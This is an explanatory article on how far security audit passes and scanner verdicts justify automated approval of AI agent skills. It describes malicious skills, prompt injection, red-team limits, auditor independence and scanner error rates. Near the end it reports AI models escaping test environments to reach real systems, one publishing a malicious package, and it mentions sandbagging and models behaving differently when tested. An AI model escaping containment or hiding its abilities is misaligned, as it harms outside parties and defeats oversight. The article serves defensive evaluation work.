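# When a passed third-party security audit can justify an automated trust decision

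## What a security verdict is and how software acts on it

A security audit examines a piece of software for ways it could cause harm or be harmed. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the software's maker nor the person about to use it. Scanners, which are programs that inspect other programs, now do much of this work. An audit produces a report and usually a verdict, a short result such as pass, fail or a score that other people or programs act on. Software makes an automated trust decision when it grants access, installs a component or gives a permission under a fixed rule, with no person judging the case. The gate is the rule that turns the verdict into a permission or a refusal. Whether a pass is enough to justify a permission depends on what the auditor looked for and what the permission allows.

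### From scan to permission

The marketplace ClawHub adopted a gate of this kind in February 2026. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as files, e-mail, a browser or a command line. A skill is a package of instructions and files that an agent loads to gain an ability, and it runs with the agent's permissions. Under this rule, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal examined every skill published, and ClawHub automatically approved any skill with the verdict "benign". OpenClaw described the rule when it announced its partnership with VirusTotal, and The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) gives the same account.

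Nous Research's *Skills System*, the manual for another agent, Hermes, describes a skill as a folder with one required text file, SKILL.md, and optional subfolders for scripts, templates and reference material. The agent starts with only a list of skill names and descriptions and opens the full text when a task needs it. The scripts are ordinary programs, and the text guides a model that can run programs. OpenClaw warned that a malicious skill could copy out private data, run commands, send messages in the user's name or fetch more code from elsewhere.

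Marketplaces make such packages easy to find and easy to plant. In early February 2026, ClawHub required only that a publisher have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The firm Koi Security had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Another directory, skills.sh, already held more than 60,000 skills when Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* announced audits by three outside firms, Gen, Socket and Snyk. The best reason for having a gate is that nobody is going to read that many skills by hand.

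To decide whether to approve a skill, ClawHub packed its files into an archive and computed a hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the archive changes. If VirusTotal already held an analysis under that hash, it returned the result at once. Otherwise ClawHub uploaded the archive, and VirusTotal's Code Insight, a tool built on the Gemini language model, read SKILL.md and its accompanying scripts. Code Insight then summarised whether the code downloads and runs outside code, touches sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour, and the summary led to one of three verdicts. ClawHub approved "benign" skills, put a warning label on "suspicious" ones but kept them available, and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. ClawHub has since reduced the scanner's role. According to its *Safety and Operations*, the VirusTotal result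 "remains telemetry", an input that does not replace the marketplace's own risk analysis.

In that case, approval let a skill appear in the marketplace without a warning, but a user still had to install it. The Hermes gate controls the installation itself. When a user requests a skill from an outside source, Hermes downloads it into quarantine, scans it for known bad patterns, and installs or deletes it according to a small table in the source code. Hermes uses its own scanner, so this is not a third-party audit, but the gate would work the same way with a third party's verdict. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) includes the table and discloses that its author sells a competing way of establishing trust.

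| Source of the skill | "safe" | "caution" | "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships with Hermes | allow | allow | allow |
| Four named repositories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, NVIDIA) | allow | allow | block |
| Everyone else | allow | block | block |
| Written by the agent itself | allow | allow | ask |

Users can override a block for "caution" with a command-line option, but not a block for "dangerous". Every entry in the "safe" column is the same, so the gate takes the author into account only when the scanner has found something. If the scanner misses an attack, the gate admits a stranger's skill on the same terms as one from a known laboratory, even though that is when the author's identity would be worth knowing.

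Other gates differ in what they do when there is no verdict. Anthropic blocks skills that fail its scan and skills whose scan has not finished. It offers the scan only to customers on its Enterprise plan, so gates on smaller plans have no verdict to use. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) attacks this restriction. In an example from JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry*, a skill is refused both because it has no completed scan and because its version is not on the project's allow-list, so a pass alone would not have been enough under those policies. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe a simpler gate, a script that runs a scanner before anything enters their skills folder and exits with an error code on any high or critical finding. Gates can also operate at points other than installation.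 VirusTotal (2026) offers a plug-in that scans files as they appear in the folders where an agent works and can quarantine those known to be bad.

### What the word leaves out

Each step in this chain loses information, starting with the scan. In 335 of the malicious skills that Koi found, the documentation told the user to install a fake prerequisite first. On Windows this was an archive on GitHub, and on macOS it was a script on a text-sharing site. Both led to programs that steal passwords and keys. Because the malware was outside the package, a fingerprint of the package covers the lure but not the malware. Only reading the text, as Code Insight attempts to do, has a chance of catching the trick. OpenClaw conceded in its announcement that an instruction in plain English triggers no virus signature, and that a well-made prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's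 orders) will not show up in a database of known threats.

Turning findings into a label loses more information. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a "Pass" on ClawHub now means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public summary, so a skill with no findings and a skill with a few low-confidence ones can both get a "Pass." Hiding them may be reasonable, since people learn to ignore a page full of false alarms, but a program that receives only the label cannot recover the hidden findings.

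A published finding has no effect on an automated decision if the gate does not check for it. On 10 March 2026, Gen passed a skill that helps an agent audit other people's code and rated its risk level "SAFE". The entry, skills.sh's *Agent Security Audit* (2026), also records that the skill has the agent take in outside code, that its template has no markers to separate this code from the agent's instructions, and that the agent may have tools for running commands. A reader can see from this that someone could plant instructions in the code under review, but a gate that checks only for the word "Pass" installs the skill.

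Software then turns the verdict into a permission, and this step discards information about the size of the possible harm. Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after a pass, weighted by the size of that harm. Suppose that one skill in a thousand is malicious despite passing (the figures are invented). If the worst it can do is spoil a document worth $10, the expected loss is one cent. If it can reach payment credentials and cost its user $500,000, the expected loss is $500, even though the verdict is the same. ClawHub publishes a separate risk level for how much power a skill appears to have, and its documentation distinguishes this from the audit status, but a gate that reads only the status ignores the risk level.

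### Malicious authors and outside attackers

A pass can mean either that a component is not malicious or that an honest system withstands attack, and the label rarely makes clear which. The first is a vetting verdict, where the adversary is the component's author, who can hide its purpose when writing it. The second is a resistance verdict, where the adversary is an outsider who can attack only through inputs the system accepts, such as an e-mail to an agent that reads e-mail.

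Anthropic's scanner looks for skills and plug-ins "built to misuse the access they're given". According to Anthropic, a pass means that the scan did not find that kind of threat, and does not guarantee that the skill is safe in other respects. A pass of this kind is a vetting verdict. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, leads to a resistance verdict.

A verdict on whether a skill is malicious and a verdict on how well an agent resists attacks need different calculations. A skill is malicious or harmless before anyone scans it, but the user does not know which. How much a pass tells the user depends on how common malicious skills are in the marketplace and how often they pass compared with harmless ones. Estimates of how often scanners get this wrong vary a good deal. With resistance, the unknown is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the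 attacker's goal. The expected harm grows with the number of attempts. If an agent stops 99% of attacks, someone who can send it a hundred such e-mails should expect about one to succeed on average. Repeated use does not add risk in this way when a scanner flags 99% of malicious skills, because a harmless skill does not become malicious after being used a hundred times.

To plan a resistance test, auditors usually group attacks that work in similar ways into categories. For an e-mail agent, one category might be orders hidden in the text of a message, and another might be orders hidden in an attached image. Within a category, the auditor can run a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance, or an adaptive test, in which the attacker revises the attacks in response to how the defence behaves. A system can accurately be labelled "Pass" after a static test and still fall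 to adaptive attacks.

Publishers of malicious components can also adapt. OpenClaw gave publishers a direct link to the full VirusTotal report on their own skills, which helps them correct false alarms but also lets malicious publishers see what to rewrite before the next upload.

Some disagreements between auditors make more sense once we separate two questions: whether a skill's author meant harm, and whether an outsider could turn the agent against its user. On 6 May 2026 Gen and Snyk both examined a skill for working with Vercel's hosting service, which has the agent read web pages, logs and comments that strangers can write. According to skills.sh's *vercel-skill* (2026), both noted this exposure, but Gen passed the skill with the level "SAFE" while Snyk rated it medium. Gen's answer is reasonable for the first question, and Snyk's is better for the second. But the two auditors don't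 consistently divide the questions this way. A week earlier Gen had failed a skill about the Hermes agent, partly because its documentation tells the user to download and run a remote script that an outsider could alter. Snyk gave the same skill only a warning, according to skills.sh's *hermes-agent* (2026), which records both verdicts. A gate that relied on Gen's verdicts would have admitted the first skill and refused the second, without any finding that either author was malicious.

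### Why a fail settles more than a pass

An auditor can prove that a system has a weakness by breaking into it, but a thousand failed attempts do not prove that it has none, because the next attack may work, or one that nobody has thought of yet. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) defines *Y* as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A bad outcome shows that a system is outside *Y*, but no observation can show that a system is inside *Y*, because something bad could still happen later.

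A claim that some measure is necessary for security implies that every member of *Y* has it. Refuting the claim would require a system that lacks the measure and can be shown to belong to *Y*. Nobody can show that a system belongs to *Y*, so no observation can refute the claim. Herley mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary, because a break-in could still happen. Security failures can therefore justify adding a precaution, but it can never be removed on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong.

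Claims of sufficiency are different, and the paper's analysis of them is more useful for audits. Anyone can observe whether a system meets all the goals an auditor sets. No observation can prove that meeting those goals is enough to avoid bad outcomes, but a single successful attack refutes that claim, typically when an attacker "steps outside" the model by using a method the goals did not cover. A gate usually relies on claims of both sufficiency and necessity. It admits whatever passed, which treats the pass as sufficient, and refuses whatever did not, which treats the pass as necessary. Break-ins will expose skills that were wrongly admitted, but wrongful refusals are rarely noticed unless the author complains and somebody investigates, because a skill that never runs cannot be observed to be harmless.

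CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar position from the practice of AI testing. After a workshop in December 2024, it wrote that red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that people should treat the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". Those conditions include the version of the model, its guardrails, the make-up of the red team, and the guesses of whoever commissioned the exercise, which determine the harms the testers look for. Most exercises cover a model by itself, although many of the harms arise from the services around it. CSET had earlier pointed out that companies use the word "red-teaming" for anything from typing awkward prompts to trying to steal the model, so a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe and secure.

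A pass still has some value. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a blog post about Herley's paper, objected that security is a spectrum, and that one thing can be more secure than another even if nothing is simply secure. Herley had anticipated this objection. If users who take a precaution fare no better than those who don't, its defenders can always explain the result away. They can say that the precaution matters only in an emergency, as lifeboats do, that attackers may have an easier route for now, or that an attack hitting one user in a million each year would take millions of users and several years to measure. Herley's solution is to state the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference. If it makes none under those conditions, that counts against the claim.

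A resistance test can meet this demand. Suppose one team makes the same 500 attempts, in the same attack categories, on two agents, and succeeds 40 times against the first and never against the second. This shows that the second agent is stronger against those attacks from that team, but not that it is secure, and another team could repeat the test and get a different result. On this view, CSET went too far when it wrote that current red-teaming of language models yields no quantifiable results about risk. That is true of a loose exercise in which nobody counts the attempts, but CSET itself proposed measurements that would help, such as running the same attacks with the guardrails on and off. Herley's caution about password strength still applies. A cracking tool can measure how many guesses a password withstands, but that resistance affects what happens to the user only if someone tries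 to guess the password. A few hundred malicious uploads to one marketplace suggest that someone will try to attack skills and agents.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. By that standard, an audit pass should be specific enough for a later attack to contradict it. Two examples are "testers who had two weeks to adapt made 500 attempts in these categories against this version with these permissions, and none succeeded" and "a scanner that flags this share of known malicious skills found nothing in this version". The word "Pass" alone is not specific enough, because a gate that receives only that word cannot determine which of these claims, if either, the auditor was prepared to make.

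## Reading the audit report: what was tested, by whom and under what conditions

A reader who knows only that a system passed can try to reconstruct the full claim. For a verdict that the system resisted attack, the claim would specify the system's version and configuration, the categories of attack it withstood and up to what date, the attackers' access and effort, and the criterion used. Leaving out any of these makes the claim sound broader without adding evidence for it.

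Configuration covers the model an agent runs on, its tools and permissions, and its safeguard settings. An agent that withstood hostile e-mails when it could only read e-mail may do badly once it can also send it. Access means what the testers could reach, from a public message box to the source code. Effort is how much time and skill they applied and how many attempts they made. The criterion is the rule for passing. An audit can give a "Pass" only if no attack succeeds in 500 attempts, or it can give one if fewer than 25 succeed.

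A vetting verdict needs slightly different wording because the auditor searches the component instead of attacking it. The wording should be that, on a given date, a ​specific version of a scanner searched a specific version of the skill for specified signs of malice and found none above a given threshold.

### Filling in a real "Pass"

Gen's "Pass" for the code-auditing skill on skills.sh is a useful case because it came with a warning about planted instructions.

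| Part of the sentence | What the entry supplies |
|---|---|
| Version | Blank: no version number and no hash |
| Configuration | Blank: no named agent or model, and only a remark that the agent may have certain tools |
| Attack categories | Partial: malicious code, obfuscation (disguised code), persistence (ways of staying on a machine) and indirect prompt injection, but no list of everything Gen looked for |
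| Access and effort | Blank: no attempted attack, no scanner version, no measure of how thorough the search was |
| Date | 10 March 2026, 03:04, with no time zone |
| Criterion | Blank: no rule for when a finding prevents a pass |

According to the entry, Gen examined an unidentified version of this skill on 10 March 2026. It found no malicious or disguised code and nothing that would stay on the machine, but it noted a way for outsiders to give the agent orders. Gen passed the skill under a rule that the entry doesn't state. This is an incomplete vetting verdict. It is not a resistance verdict, because the entry records no attempt to plant an instruction in code and see what an agent did with it.

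Gen gave the skill some credit for a "defensive design" because its checklist tells the agent to verify that the code under review sanitises its inputs, which means removing or neutralising dangerous content. That check protects people who use the reviewed code, but it doesn't address the weakness Gen had just described, because the agent still reads the code unfiltered.

Some of the missing details would be easy to supply. A hash of the files, like the one ClawHub computes before a scan, would identify the version the verdict covers. Without a hash, a person could search the publisher's change history for the version that was current at about three that morning, but an automated gate can't do this reliably. The configuration is harder to specify because the same skill may run on many agents with different tools. Gen would have to choose a few configurations and name them.

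### What fuller reports supply

Paid assessments disclose more about what was tested, by whom and under what conditions, though the details they disclose vary. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents launched in 2025 by a venture-backed startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, safety and reliability. AIUC also tests the agent by attacking it. Schellman (2026), the scheme's first authorised auditor, announced that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number above 5,000.

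The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a method in which an assessor judges a list of claims about a product. In November 2026 the security company NCC Group applied it to AI Gateway, a product from the British firm FIOR that checks what AI agents try to do and blocks actions they have no permission for. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that, of 72 claims, none was unmet and one was in doubt.

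Common Criteria, which is much older, is the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that laboratories use to evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls for government certification schemes.

| Part of the sentence | AIUC-1 | FIOR's assessment | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Depends on how precisely the report states its scope | 26.2 only | The exact version evaluated |
| Configuration | The vendor chooses the agent, tools and data flows | The product and its public connections | Set out in a document the vendor writes |
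| Attack categories | Include prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls | None: the claims concern design, building and upkeep | Threats named in the vendor's document |
| Access and effort | A number of scenarios, but no attacker strength | A "commodity" threat | Attacker strength, graded from Basic to High |
| Date | Annual audit with quarterly retests | Report of 9 November 2026 | Date of the certificate |
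| Criterion | Conformance with the controls | Each claim met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption | No weakness that an attacker of the stated strength could exploit |

The biggest gap in an AIUC-1 certificate is its scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and setting to certify, as Zeltser points out. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, explains that the controls depend on each agent's capabilities. A vendor could therefore certify a support agent that only answers questions and sell a version that also issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to expect a report on "the agent" not to cover what they use.

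The criterion for passing is also unclear. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require the vendor to appoint third parties to evaluate the agent's robustness at least every three months. As worded, a vendor could meet such a control by arranging the evaluation, whatever the results. Zeltser adds that documents alone can be enough for some of the safety and society controls. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the technical tests but doesn't give an attack success rate above which an agent fails.

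A large number of scenarios also does not show how hard the testers tried. A static test with 5,000 prepared attacks covers more attacks than an adaptive test with 50, but a patient attacker who revises one attack fifty times may get further. According to Mindgard, AIUC updates its scenarios every quarter, but this only keeps them recent and does not make them adaptive.

NCC Group's assessment of FIOR is precise about the version, and later releases need a new assessment, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the gateway stops a misbehaving agent. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) explains that the method covers how well a product resists attack through its public connections, not how well it performs its intended function, "security or otherwise". The claims include that the developers fix defects found in testing, that the product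 has no default passwords and that it validates the data it receives. Assessors can judge such claims by inspecting documents, interviewing staff or checking test results. A buyer who lets agents act because FIOR's gateway "passed" would be relying on its ability to stop misbehaving agents, which NCC Group did not assess.

A count of the claims met also doesn't show how much each one matters. The doubt was about accessibility, as FIOR had not satisfied the assessors that people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the gateway securely. A gate that requires every claim to be met would reject the product for this reason, while one that tolerates a single doubt would accept it even if the doubt were about stolen credentials. The assessment report also documents connections from the gateway to a system that FIOR hosts, although FIOR had said that no information leaves the customer's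 organisation. Biometric Update notes that the report does not specify what data these connections carry, so the company's claim needs clarifying. A gate that checks only the count would miss this. The NCSC evidently did not intend such a use, since Becrypt, another vendor with an assessed product, quotes it as wanting assurance to "support informed decision-making".

Common Criteria is the most explicit about the attacker. Its requirement for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, has five levels. At levels 1 and 2 the product must resist an attacker with "Basic" attack potential, at level 3 "Enhanced-Basic", at level 4 "Moderate" and at level 5 "High". The laboratory calculates the potential an attack requires by adding points for the time it takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it and equipment.

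In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to two weeks (2 points), using public information, unlimited access and standard equipment (no points), scores 8. Anything up to 9 is Basic, so a product with that weakness fails even the lowest level. If the expert also needed sensitive design information (7 points), the score would be 15, which is Moderate, and the product could pass at level 3 but not at level 4. A prompt injection that a layperson can write in an afternoon would score zero, so an agent that follows it does not resist even the weakest attacker on the scale.

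A high level can still cover very little. The vendor writes the security target, which sets out what the laboratory will examine, in which configuration and against which threats, although a government buyer can insist on a standard set of requirements. AIUC-1 gives its applicants the same freedom to set the scope. Outside security certification, a 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

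### Who pays and who writes the rules

Even a complete statement in an audit report is worth little if the person who wrote it had reasons to be lenient. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Schellman collects evidence and writes the audit report, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the operational controls. The vendor chooses its auditor. Some vendors also contribute to the standard. ElevenLabs, for example, is a technical contributor to AIUC-1 and holds an AIUC-1 certificate.

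Zeltser reports Zack Korman's criticism that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. He also notes that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, an older report on how service companies protect data.

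AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money when a certified agent caused an insured loss. This is a serious reply, because most auditors do not pay when their clients fail, but the strength of the incentive depends on the sums involved. Suppose a stricter test would drive away a client worth $100,000 a year but reduce the chance of a $1 million claim by two percentage points (the figures are invented). AIUC would save $20,000 in expected claims and lose $100,000 in business, so it would do better by being lenient. If the possible claim were $10 million, it would save $200,000 and do better by being strict.

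The reply also depends on AIUC bearing the loss. A firm that earns commission on policies backed by another insurer loses much less from a bad claim, unless its commission falls when claims rise. No insurer has this incentive for harm that its policies exclude. A buyer who relies on the founders' argument should therefore ask who carries the risk and what the policy covers. The insured party may be the vendor, even though the damage falls on the buyer.

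A separate conflict of interest arises before the audit begins. According to Schellman, AIUC identifies gaps in the vendor's controls, works with the vendor to close them, and then tests the result. This help is good for security, but it gives AIUC a stake in finding that its own advice worked. Schellman emphasises that it acts only as an assessor, not as an adviser, which helps with the document audit but not with AIUC's tests.

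Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, argues in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. She was criticising the White House accord of September 2026, which calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai sells such assessments, and in the same article she praises a joint offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification, but her test is still fair to apply to AIUC. The problem extends beyond AIUC. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate.

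### Grades of independence

Calling an auditor "independent" hides these differences. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose three separate grades from 0 to 3 and treat the lowest as the grade of the whole audit.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators | Another team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
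| What the auditor shares with the agent | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI component, or a fixed check that others can repeat |
| Who could alter the evidence unnoticed | The agent itself | The agent's operator or provider | The provider, but only before it commits the record to a log with outside witnesses | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the record |

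An audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores because an attacker needs only one way in. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets grade 0 if the auditor uses the same model as the agent and accepts the agent's own account of its actions. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a 2 on one scale may not be equivalent to a 2 on another, so splitting a level could change the grade of an unchanged audit. Asking for all three scores is safer than asking for only the lowest.

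The row on shared components matters because more and more auditors are themselves AI models, and similar models tend to miss the same things. Let *p* be the chance that the agent misses a fault, and suppose the auditor misses it equally often. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the fault is then

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10% and no correlation, both miss 1% of faults. With perfect correlation, both miss 10% and the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a realistic correlation from earlier work on language models as judges, in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. That implies ρ of about 0.44, at which both miss about 5%. In this example, a second model from another vendor therefore halves the missed faults, whereas a fully independent one would cut them by 90%.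 The judges were scoring text, not auditing agents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different kinds of audit would expose a prompt injection that the agent had missed. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would find and report it 8.9% of the time, and an internal team using the same family would do so 5.9% of the time. For an outside firm that shares no AI components with the agent, the figure is 77.3%. These percentages follow from assumed values (for instance, that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds), and nobody has measured them on real audits. But they show how an auditor with no financial conflict could still miss the injection because it uses the same model family as the agent.

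This also matters for marketplace gates. If a user's agent runs on Gemini, as VirusTotal's Code Insight does, wording that misleads the agent may also mislead the scanner, so a pass is weaker evidence for that user than for someone whose agent runs on a different model. Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that "unknown is not independent", so they allow at most a 1 for this part when an auditor does not disclose its model and tools.

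Genuine evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a firm that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings may have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the firm's software would accept. A signed hash of such a reading proves that nobody changed it, but covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor excluded and why. The same precaution would help with a skill scanner that stops after a fixed number of files, since an attacker who knew the limit could place a malicious file after it.

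### What the auditor could see

Honest auditors still differ in how much they can find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable models. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a colleague are among the authors, though authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

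At level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a system through its programming interface and largely trust what the company tells them. A suitable conclusion would be that three weeks of testing with this access produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is more informative than most passes because it includes the access, effort and attack category, but it still needs the system version and the criterion used.

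A level 2 audit takes months. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff, read internal records and check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. That last check matters for any automated trust decision, because the decision applies the audit's verdict to whatever is running now. Level 3 adds years of continuous monitoring with full access to the models, and someone other than the audited company must pay. Level 4 is meant to detect even well-resourced deception, partly by verifying the hardware. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2 and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

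Even at level 2, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That may be reasonable for a large developer with a reputation to lose, but when a skill comes from an unknown publisher, vetting should determine whether the publisher is deceptive. A marketplace therefore has to examine the files, and ideally run them, without relying on the publisher's account. Asking publishers for more documents does not solve this problem.

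Greater access does not make the evidence trustworthy either. An auditor with complete access to the company's logs would score only 1 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale if the company could have rewritten those logs.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so its behaviour in a test may not show how it acts in ordinary use. In level 2 audits, Brundage and colleagues include a search for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

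### When the test environment is not what the report describes

A commentary in SC Media summarises disclosures from several AI developers who discovered in 2026 that their tests had not run under the conditions they had recorded. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments run by third parties. In one, a model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

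OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test by the evaluation firm Irregular. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site while treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario. In OpenAI's July incident, by contrast, agents escaped an internal test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems, which a better written contract with an outside evaluator would not have prevented.

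If a verdict has already been issued, such a fault makes its description of the configuration false and can bias the result in either direction. When testers want to know whether a model can break into systems, internet access may let it download tools or look up answers, which makes it seem more capable than it is. When they want to know whether a product withstands attack, attempts sent to the wrong machine count as failures and make the product seem more secure. If an agent withstood all 500 attempts but 100 never reached it, the evidence is only 400 failed attempts. If the evaluator cannot tell how many attempts never reached the agent, the reader does not know how many failures to count.

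Anthropic counted three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, in which a model reached a real system. Many other runs could have had the same open connection without the model using it, and those runs would not have met the stated conditions either. A fault in one evaluator's setup can also affect verdicts on several companies' products, so two passes from the same evaluator are weaker evidence than they appear.

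The SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would list the test environment's version, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguard settings, whether other customers shared the environment, and a reference to the stored evidence. Evaluators would also have to notify customers of any serious defect in an environment used for their tests, even if it was found during someone else's test, and on request would identify which of those customers' past runs it affected. For the test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, the network entry would have been the important one, because the instructions did not match the real connection.

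An automated gate could store the test run's reference with each permission it grants. If it then received notice that a test environment was faulty, it could find the permissions that depended on that environment and suspend them until someone repeated the test. At present a company would have to trace them by hand, possibly after the evaluator had deleted the logs. A run record that the evaluator can edit afterwards rates only a 1 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, so the evaluator should sign the record and deposit its hash with an outside party on the day of the run.

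## How far a clean scan lowers the chance that a component is malicious

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a skill is malicious after it has passed vetting. That probability depends on how common malicious skills are and how often they pass compared with harmless ones.

### The odds after a pass

Sensitivity, which most papers on malware call "recall", is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. A malicious skill therefore passes with probability 1 − sensitivity, and a harmless one with probability 1 − false-positive rate. Write P(malicious | pass) for the chance that a skill is malicious given that it passed. Bayes' rule gives

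P(malicious | pass) = P(pass | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(pass)

P(harmless | pass) = P(pass | harmless) × P(harmless) / P(pass)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(pass), the overall share of skills that pass, and leaves

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate).

The odds that a skill is malicious are the chance that it is malicious divided by the chance that it is harmless, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of a pass gives the odds after a pass. This ratio is the share of malicious skills that pass divided by the share of harmless skills that pass. If the ratio is 0, no malicious skill passes. If it is 1, malicious and harmless skills pass equally often, and the user learns nothing from a pass. If it is above 1, a pass makes the skill more likely to be malicious.

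*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner, in its default form, passed 7 of the malicious skills (8.75%) and 27 of the harmless ones (45%), so a malicious skill was 0.19 times as likely to pass as a harmless one. If 5% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious, a pass lowers the odds that a skill is malicious from 0.053 to 0.010, and the probability from 5% to about 1.0%.

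If 500 of 10,000 skills are malicious, Cisco's scanner passes about 44 of them and 4,275 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so about 1.0% of the skills that pass are malicious. But the gate also refuses 5,225 harmless skills, 55% of them, to stop 456 malicious ones, so only 8% of its refusals are correct. In the test, 69% of the scanner's flags were correct, but more than half of the test skills were malicious. The share of correct flags depends on that mix, so a buyer can't assume the test figure will hold in a marketplace.

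| Scanner | Malicious flagged, of 80 | Harmless flagged, of 60 | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance after a pass, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 | 0.19 | 1.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.45 | 2.3% |
| YARA, a general pattern matcher | 73 | 49 | 0.48 | 2.5% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's scanner for open-source packages | 26 | 17 | 0.94 | 4.7% |
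| Pipeline built by Truong-Le and colleagues | 68 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.9% |

A pass from OSS-Detect-Backdoor barely lowers the chance that a skill is malicious. Malicious skills passed 67.5% of the time and harmless ones 72% of the time, so a pass lowers a 5% chance of malice only to 4.7%. Requiring a pass would also reject 28% of harmless skills.

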